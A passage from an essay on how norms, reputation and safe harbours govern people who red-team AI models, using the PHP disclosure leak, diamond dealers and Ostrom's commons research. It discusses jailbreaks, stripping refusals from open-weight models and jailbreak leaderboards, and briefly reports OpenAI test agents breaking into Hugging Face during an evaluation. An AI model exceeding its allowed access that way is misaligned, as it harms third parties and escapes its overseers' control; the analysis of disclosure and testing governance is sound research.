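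A long-standing reputation encourages testers to show restraint only if their audience values it. On a forum that rewards whoever breaks a new model first, the person with the most followers may feel the most pressure to publish early. Contest platforms and bounty companies can do better because they record whether testers followed the rules as well as what they found.

### Models that anyone can download

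When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own computer. OpenAI released two such open-weight models in August 2025 and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in them. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the licence let people use and change the models freely, so OpenAI gave up its power to enforce safeguards or revoke access if harm emerged.

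Once Hanna has downloaded a model, she isn't entering anyone else's system, so she needs no authorisation, and the developer has no account to close. Some developers attach conditions to their downloads, as Meta did with Llama 2. But if she breaks those conditions, a company that never sees her prompts is unlikely to find out, and it cannot delete her copy.

Only criminal law and her own restraint then govern what the tester does. Making CSAM would still be a crime, but hardly any American law limits what she may ask about biology or chemistry. She alone decides whether to remove the model's refusals, how many answers to collect and who gets to see them.

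Waiting for a fix also makes less sense. The developer can improve its next model, but it cannot repair copies that thousands of strangers already have. If Hanna kept a jailbreak secret for 90 days, those copies would be just as vulnerable afterwards. Publishing it would probably do less harm than publishing one for a hosted model, though, because anyone determined enough can remove the model's refusals instead. It is the dangerous answers themselves that she needs to keep secret.

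### Lessons from the PHP leak

Software security has measurements of what happens when people find flaws faster than others can fix them. In these cases AI tests ordinary code for mistakes, so the comparison with testing an AI model is only partial. But the testers rely on the same custom of coordinated disclosure.

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026 researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that an AI model helped but that a human decided where to look. The researchers told PHP's maintainers and kept the flaws secret for about two months while the maintainers prepared a fix.

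On 20 October a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaked word of the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the maintainers' review, says the flaws' official identifiers circulated without technical details. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to the afternoon of 21 October.

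The people who had agreed to wait then made matters worse by releasing details early. Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The next morning, the software company Chainguard published versions of PHP with the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. This was risky because attackers can often work out a flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one. An independent researcher also published a working attack before the release, according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*.

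A contract might have deterred some of this, but most of the people involved were bound only by a promise. Akamai, which sells protection for websites, notes that such secrecy agreements are not legally binding and work because the participants want them to. It blames companies that use early knowledge for marketing. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes a similar complaint about an unnamed vendor that switched on a visible defence early. Both companies compete in this market and have a motive to criticise rivals. Even so, the sequence of events suggests that a known name and a reputation are not enough to ensure secrecy when being first brings publicity, and the anonymous leaker gave away the least technical information.

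Others may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, three days earlier, and does not know how the attacker learned of them. Either someone had disclosed the flaws privately or someone else had found them independently.

Organisations including the Metropolitan Police and parts of the Dutch government took websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes a serious one, in which an attacker got into a network affiliated with the US government and decrypted a password that gave access to its list of users. The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit reliably, which was due to luck rather than anyone's restraint.

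### When there are too many flaws to keep secret

The PHP maintainers had two flaws to keep secret, while software makers as a whole now have tens of thousands to deal with. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count a day later was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

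The usual 90-day wait works only if the maker can produce a fix in that time. In November Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. If Anthropic published the rest when their deadlines expired, attackers would get thousands of unrepaired flaws at once, but if it kept waiting, the deadline would not press maintainers to fix them.

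Waiting also works only if nobody else is about to find the same flaw, which is much less likely when many researchers run similar AI tools on the same code. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the maintainer Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to treat every such flaw as "trivially discoverable by others" and give up on secrecy. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, agreed that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). On a private list, reporters cannot see what others have already reported, so the maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

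In a May 2026 email quoted in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026), Torvalds proposed a rule that any security flaw found by AI is public. The Linux kernel project adopted softer guidance. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*, people should normally discuss AI-assisted findings in public but keep any working attack code private. Urgent flaws that are easy to exploit still go to the private list. The kernel team had never offered much secrecy. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, allows a delay of seven days once a fix exists, or 14 in exceptional cases, and says that the team cannot sign non-disclosure agreements.

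Curl has gone almost as far. Stenberg ended its bounty in January because AI-generated reports were swamping the team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Since 26 October researchers have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and the team handles only the more serious ones privately. Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the publicly reported flaws. But he says the maintainers were close to breaking point, and he hopes outsiders will share the work.

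These changes may be less dangerous than they sound. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, by VulnCheck's count. The same share of twice as many flaws could still mean about twice as many attacks to defend against, but Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) found no rise in the US government's list of exploited flaws by July. Many companies also find their own flaws, so they don't have to trust an outsider to keep quiet about them. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update. But attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

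Unlike PHP's maintainers, developers of hosted AI models can change the safeguards on their own servers without asking millions of website owners to install anything, so a tester may need to keep a flaw secret for only days. But a jailbreak is often harder to fix completely than a coding mistake. Large numbers of testers will also find the same jailbreaks independently, as Torvalds expects with software bugs, so a long secrecy period mostly restrains people who would have been careful anyway.

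### How much openness helps

Supporters of open testing argue that more people find more flaws. Austin Carson, who helped organise the 2023 event, told KQED that people with different backgrounds talk and think differently, so they will use a model in ways its developers would not. There is some evidence for this from a Gray Swan contest that NIST analysed. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and they succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models.

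That doesn't prove the crowd was necessary. The participants averaged about 600 attempts each, and a small team that tried as often might have done as well. Nobody seems to have compared a large group with a small one on the same model. Automated tools make the question more pressing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that one non-profit ran 1,500 attacks, built from public methods, on each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at a cost of roughly $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

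The same test better supports openness about results. All four developers could have read about the public methods, but only two had defended their models against them. Customers and regulators would have had little way of knowing this without an outside comparison. They can act on FAR.AI's figures without seeing any working prompts.

Another argument is that some makers repair a flaw only when they expect the public to learn of it. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). They hadn't thought it urgent and could not agree on a fix that would keep other software working. This is good evidence that makers can take too long when the timing is left to them, but it doesn't support leaking. The researchers had privately shown the maintainers what an attacker could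 do, and the maintainers had then prepared the fix and scheduled its release, which the leak brought forward by a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic could make their biological bounties more open without giving up much safety. They have good reason to keep the test questions and any dangerous answers secret indefinitely, but less reason to stop participants from disclosing whether a jailbreak worked, how long the repair took and whether it held. They could let participants publish those facts after an agreed delay, and warn other developers privately as soon as they find a flaw.

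## When professional restraint holds: the cases compared

The table compares what each of the eight cases left to the testers' own restraint, and how well that restraint held.

| Case | Who authorises the test | Who gets no cover | What testers decide for themselves | What enforces restraint | How restraint fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on good-faith hackers | Nobody; federal prosecutors decline to charge | People facing state charges or private lawsuits | How much data to copy, when to publish | Credit, bounties, peers' opinion | Better among people with careers than among secret sellers of flaws |
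| Refused copyright exemption | Nobody; the law probably doesn't apply | People who must break a real lock to study bias | What harmful output to print | Peers' opinion, account closures | Most took precautions; one artist evaded a ban |
| Company promises | The company, for its own systems | Most outsiders, at most companies | How thorough a test to run | Loss of accounts and access | Little evidence yet |
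| Child abuse imagery | In Britain a minister; in the US nobody | Everyone, as of late October 2026 | How many images to make | Criminal law, later fines | Untested |
| Biological and nuclear weapons | Governments and developers, for chosen testers | Independent researchers | What to record and publish | Security clearances, funders, peers | Pauses in biology held; finished papers came out |
| Evaluators who depend on developers | The developer, by contract | Evaluators it doesn't invite | Whether to report bad news | Reputation, donors | METR published criticism, with redactions |
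| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI, for its own machines | Hugging Face never agreed | When to stop the test | Careers, internal rules | No known order to attack, but agents attacked |
| Contests, bounties and anonymous testers | The organiser or company | People who post without an agreement | What to publish, and when | Prizes, contracts, track records | The PHP secret leaked; little evidence on contests |

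Restraint held best when biologists paused their experiments in 1974 and 2012. It failed in the last day before the PHP fix, when several people published early. Most of the people in both the biology and PHP cases had reputations and careers to protect, so that is evidently not enough to ensure restraint.

### Why ranchers and diamond dealers stay out of court

In *Order without Law*, the law professor Robert Ellickson (1991) studied what happened in Shasta County, California, when escaped cattle damaged a neighbour's land. According to *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of the book, the neighbours almost never went to court, even under severe provocation. They followed their own rules about who should pay for what and largely ignored the legal ones.

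Ellickson's thesis is that close-knit groups, where power is widely spread and people hear how others have behaved, tend to develop rules that serve their members well. It does not imply that those rules serve anyone outside the group. In one of his examples, professors photocopy each other's articles in breach of copyright, which suits the professors but not necessarily the publishers. AI testers and developers could similarly settle on habits that are comfortable for both but bad for the public.

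*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes a group with much more money at stake, the New York Diamond Dealers Club. Members made binding deals with a handshake and a few words of Hebrew and Yiddish. They took disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and a member who sued another in court risked a fine or expulsion. Bernstein called what kept them honest a "reputation bond", roughly the present value of the future business a dealer would lose by breaking a promise.

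The club worked hard to keep that bond strong. A new member needed two years in the trade. The club displayed his photograph for ten days so that others could object, and he then spent two years on probation. A visiting dealer needed a member to vouch for him and accept financial responsibility for what he did there. This resembles the proposal that a university grant access to AI models and answer for any misuse.

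Dealers also knew where reputation worked badly. A buyer who regretted an offer could avoid the seller's calls until it expired, and nobody could prove he was hiding. The rules therefore let the seller write an acceptance on the sealed packet and have a club director certify the time. Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly because someone might gain enough from cheating once at those prices to accept the loss of his reputation.

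Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems pose a related problem, because each user gains by taking a little too much. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom looked for what the long-lasting systems had in common. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and most users had a say in the rules. The monitors were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders. In a later review of more than 100 studies that had assessed such principles, about two-thirds supported the pattern.

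AI testing meets few of these conditions. Nobody has a list of the people who test chatbots, and most testers cannot see one another's work. The close-knit parts of the field are the evaluators, the developers' own staff and perhaps the regular contest winners.

### A small model of one tester's choice

Suppose Hanna has found a reliable jailbreak and promised to keep it secret for 90 days. Breaking the promise would bring her a one-off gain, *g*, perhaps in publicity or consulting work. If people find out that she broke it, she loses her good standing, which is worth *v* a year in grants, invitations and access. The chance that they find out is *p*. The weight she puts on next year's income compared with this year's is *d*, which is between 0 and 1.

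Losing *v* every year from next year onwards costs her *v* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which adds up to *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*). If Hanna were purely selfish, she would keep her promise as long as

*g* ≤ *p* × *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The right-hand side is Bernstein's reputation bond multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The illustrative numbers below assume a gain of $20,000 and good standing worth $10,000 a year in every row.

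| Tester | *p* | *d* | Expected loss | Keeps the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known researcher with a steady career | 0.9 | 0.9 | $81,000 | Yes |
| Anonymous researcher | 0.1 | 0.9 | $9,000 | No |
| Known firm that is short of money | 0.9 | 0.6 | $13,500 | No |

The anonymous researcher would start keeping the promise if the chance of identification rose above about 22%. The firm would need a *d* of about 0.69 to do the same. A company that could run out of money this year gains little from a good reputation in five years, even if its managers are no less honest than the researcher.

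The formula assumes that the loss of standing is permanent. If colleagues forgave the known researcher after two years, her expected loss would fall to about $15,400 and she would publish. If they took three years, the loss would be about $22,000, just enough to stop her. A profession that quickly forgives people who break secrecy agreements may therefore have trouble enforcing them.

### What happens as testers multiply

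If each tester independently has a 1% chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one of *N* testers breaks it is 1 − 0.99^*N*. That is about 10% for 10 testers, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. For a group of 1,000 to be as safe as the group of 10, each tester's chance of breaking the norm would have to be about a hundred times lower, or 0.01%.

This is a problem mainly for secrets, because one leak is enough to expose them. If the norm is to avoid overloading a company's servers, one careless tester in 1,000 does limited damage. Testers also don't act independently. One early publication may encourage others, and strong public criticism may deter them.

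People who break the norm may have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which anyone can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for everyone, estimates the value of publishing with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to overestimate the value.

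The effect is strong even in small groups. Suppose publication would do harm, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected little harm when he released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

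The person who leaked word of the PHP flaws seems to have meant well. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the leaker, a self-employed consultant who posted as petecooper, wanted to warn people who update PHP on a four-week cycle. A contact and the contact's own source had both said there was no embargo. The consultant apologised and took full responsibility. The mistake was a factual one, and it arose because people passed on news of the flaws without the embargo attached to it.

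Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence before anyone acts. People can also discount their own optimism by asking what it would mean if everyone else had looked at the same discovery and kept quiet. Under the paper's assumptions, someone in a group of two should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. If neither remedy is practical, people can defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote even if they privately disagree.

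*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, points out that the full curse applies only to people who act naively on their own judgement. It analyses a group whose members all reason carefully about why the others have kept quiet. Suppose there are 15 of them, each person's impression is right 75% of the time, and publication is as likely to be good as bad. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would come out about 99% of the time. The careful reasoners each publish only about 15% of the time when their impression is favourable. By the same formulas, a harmful paper still comes out about 43% of the time, and a useful one stays unpublished about 18% of the time.

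A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so Hanna would do better to consult colleagues than to reason alone, however cleverly. But consulting them might mean showing them the nerve agent answers. She could instead describe the finding in general terms and ask whether they would publish something like it.

The main objection to this advice is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear their principle would have done good in the past, because many advances came from people who ignored what everyone around them thought. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to doubt the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies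 may have been too deferential, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

In AI testing, whether professional restraint holds probably depends on what someone wants to publish. A working recipe for a weapon can't be taken back once published, and it takes only one publisher to spread it. An embarrassing finding about a company's safety testing is more like the documents Ellsberg leaked, and legal threats and contracts already discourage people from publishing it.

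The curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block something useful. Suppose a report has a true value of +1, but the evaluator, the developer, a lawyer and a funder can each block it. With the same random errors, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. An evaluation contract that gives several parties a veto will therefore suppress useful reports even if everyone is honest.

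### The race to publish

Waiting makes less sense for a tester who expects someone else to find the same flaw soon. That can happen quickly, as it did with PHP. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to attack PHP, and OpenAI independently found the same cause, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. Wiz began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings five days later.

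Maintainers disagree about how typical this is. In the mailing-list discussion that Coopersmith joined, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing program Samba, said the project received duplicate reports of maybe a third of its valid security bugs. Clemens Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, had also seen separate groups using AI report the same flaw during the secrecy period. But another participant, replying to Coopersmith, had reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project without hearing of a duplicate. That would be unlikely if a third of that project's bugs were also reported more than once, so the rate probably varies a lot between projects.

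The formula can include the race to publish. Suppose being first is worth $30,000 to Hanna, and each rival has a 1% chance of publishing the same jailbreak during her 90 days. Waiting costs her about $2,900 on average with 10 rivals, about $19,000 with 100, and nearly the full $30,000 with 1,000. The anonymous researcher, whose expected punishment was $9,000, would stop waiting at about 36 rivals. The 1% chance of a breach is then no longer fixed, because each extra tester gives the others a reason to hurry.

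A selfless tester also faces pressure to publish early. If others will probably publish within weeks, staying silent protects few people, while an early warning might help some people defend themselves. Colleagues may also change the norm instead of punishing everyone who breaks it, as the Linux kernel project did for AI-assisted findings.

### How well the formula fits the cases

The biologists had good reason to keep to their pauses, since colleagues would probably have noticed a breach and years of public grants were at stake. The hackers who extorted Uber expected to stay anonymous and wanted $100,000, so they had less reason to hold back.

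The PHP leaks fit the formula less well. Chainguard released its early fix under its own name, so the chance of identification was close to 100%. Tom's Hardware reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision on LinkedIn, saying he had consulted several other researchers and told the group immediately afterwards. So *p* should be the chance that someone identifies the culprit and also acts on it.

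Standing also depends on whose opinion counts. The artist who kept opening new Midjourney accounts broke the company's rules but lost no standing among researchers, some of whom became his co-authors. Even the diamond dealers sometimes punished the wrong thing. In the early 1980s their club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press but, according to Bernstein, really for publishing a price list. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled and rejoined, and by 1992 dealers around the world relied on his list. A close-knit group of AI testers and developers could also shun someone for publishing a comparison that customers need.

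The formula predicts too little restraint from people nobody is watching. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, players shared a resource and could see only the group's total use of it. Without discussion, they overused it even more than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. When they could talk face to face, they often kept their promises, although nobody could tell who had broken one. In a field experiment in north-eastern Brazil, 87% of fishers contributed to a common fund in the first round. Those who gave more also showed more restraint on the lake, where they used nets with larger holes that let young fish escape.

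Guilt can be treated as an extra cost of breaking the promise. The anonymous researcher in the example would keep her promise if avoiding guilt were worth at least $11,000 to her. Many people probably feel at least that strongly about publishing weapons advice, but far fewer would about posting a chatbot's rude answer. With 1,000 testers, though, whether everyone keeps the promise depends on the person with the weakest conscience.

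The formula applies fairly easily to a long-used pseudonym, because *p* is then the chance that people connect the leak to the pseudonym, whether or not they know who is behind it.

Evaluators such as METR are expected to be candid, so they break the norm by leaving something out. They gain continued access to the developer, and *p*, the chance that readers discover the omission, is usually small. With the table's numbers, an evaluator would benefit from staying silent. The pollution auditors in Gujarat behaved much as this predicts until researchers changed who paid them and rechecked their readings. METR has published criticism anyway. It may simply care about the answer, but its donors also support it because it is independent, so a reputation for softness could hurt it more than losing one company's goodwill.

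The formula applies least to the Hugging Face break-in. It covers OpenAI's staff, but the agents had no career or future to protect. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Testers can reduce the pressure to keep trying by giving agents an acceptable way to stop. But they have to exercise most of their restraint by containing the agents and ending the test early, because the people who would normally feel ashamed of a break-in may not know that one is happening.

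### How safe harbour conditions change the odds

Registration mainly raises *p*. If the anonymous researcher in the example had to give her name before testing, her expected loss would rise from $9,000 to as much as $81,000. Registration also deters some testers, either because they will not bother to register or because they will not trust the company with their names. They may include critics who work for the company's customers or hope to work for the company itself. An independent platform could reduce this problem by holding the names and revealing one only if its own reviewers find a serious breach.

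Companies can also directly limit how many people take part. GitHub now has separate public and private bounty programmes. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) links this change to the volume of reports GitHub was receiving. A private programme is also easier to keep secret, and it lets the company choose whose reports it receives.

Limits on scope reduce *g* by preventing testers from obtaining the most valuable or dangerous results. Participants in a trial that uses a harmless virus have little worth leaking. The diamond dealers did something similar by auctioning their largest stones. But testers learn nothing about what lies outside the limits, and a company that sets them can exclude subjects on which it expects to do badly. An independent body could set the scope for the most serious risks, though it would need to know enough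 about the system to do it well.

A duty to report raises *p* for impostors, who usually have no report to show. Fast credit for private reports also lowers *g*, because the tester no longer has to publish to prove she was first. But the company learns the result before the public does and may use the time to argue or delay. Reporting also lets more people know the secret, and they may be less careful than the person who found the flaw. If 50 people at various companies receive an advance warning, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39%.

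Named authorisation changes more than the other conditions do. A minister who approves five testers knows who they are and can inspect them, and losing approval could end that part of their work. If each tester has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 5%. But the minister or developer who chooses the five can choose agreeable ones. The testers will also know that they might lose their place over an unwelcome report, so the condition that makes them careful with dangerous material may also make them too careful about what they say. Fixed terms and published reasons for withdrawal would help by stopping an authority from quietly dropping a tester it found annoying.

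### Whether formal rules displace informal ones

Putting a norm into a contract or a law can weaken it. Ostrom describes an experiment in Colombia in which villagers who depended on local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting trees. In five villages, people could discuss the problem face to face. In five others, the experimenters imposed a limit set at the best level for the group. Each person there had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and anyone caught over the limit paid a penalty that the others never heard about. The villagers who were given a limit harvested more than those who had only talked.

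Other studies have found that outside regulation can "crowd out" voluntary cooperation. People may see the limit as the authority's responsibility, or treat the fine as a price they can afford if inspections are rare. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work adds that rules imposed from outside have less legitimacy and people are more likely to break them.

The Colombian villages with the rule had no discussion, so the comparison shows only that talking worked better than a weak rule. It doesn't show that adding a rule to an existing discussion makes things worse. Inspections were rare and penalties were secret, so nobody's reputation was at risk. A safe harbour that publicly removed a tester's access after a serious breach would work quite differently.

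Formal penalties worked best in the laboratory when the players had chosen them. When players could fine one another but not talk, they used fines so freely that the costs cancelled out much of the benefit. When they could talk first and then chose to adopt fines, they earned about 90% of the best possible result, even after paying the fines. Similarly, irrigation systems in Nepal that farmers ran themselves, with their own monitors and penalties, generally had better-maintained channels and produced more rice than government systems did.

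The diamond club combined formal rules with informal pressure. Its arbitrators could fine or expel a member, but Bernstein concludes that their decisions worked because an expelled member would lose business. The arbitrators also kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly, which gave him a good reason to pay and a chance to restore his reputation. HackerOne's guidance for AI testing is similar in that it refers disputes about good faith to the research community's best practices. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen as saying that testing "breaks down when expectations are unclear". If so, a written text could help AI researchers agree on a custom that they have not yet settled.

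Formal rules can clearly help where informal pressure is weak or encourages poor conduct. The inspection of financial auditors and the Gujarat reforms were both meant to displace informal pressure from clients who wanted favourable reports. The same reasoning supports inspecting AI evaluators whom developers choose and pay.

Asilomar lies in between, because the scientists made their own rules before a funder enforced them. The insulin team destroyed its results, which suggests that scientists still felt the obligation behind the rule after it became formal. But this is only one incident, and the team also had grants to protect.

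Safe harbours for AI could treat a first offence more lightly, as Ostrom's long-lasting systems did. A tester who breaks one condition of a safe harbour may lose the whole protection at once. If Fernhill's employee deletes an image a day late and thinks she could be prosecuted, she has a strong reason to hide the mistake. A warning or a small fine would make it much easier for her to report it, and the authority could still withdraw her permission if it happened again.
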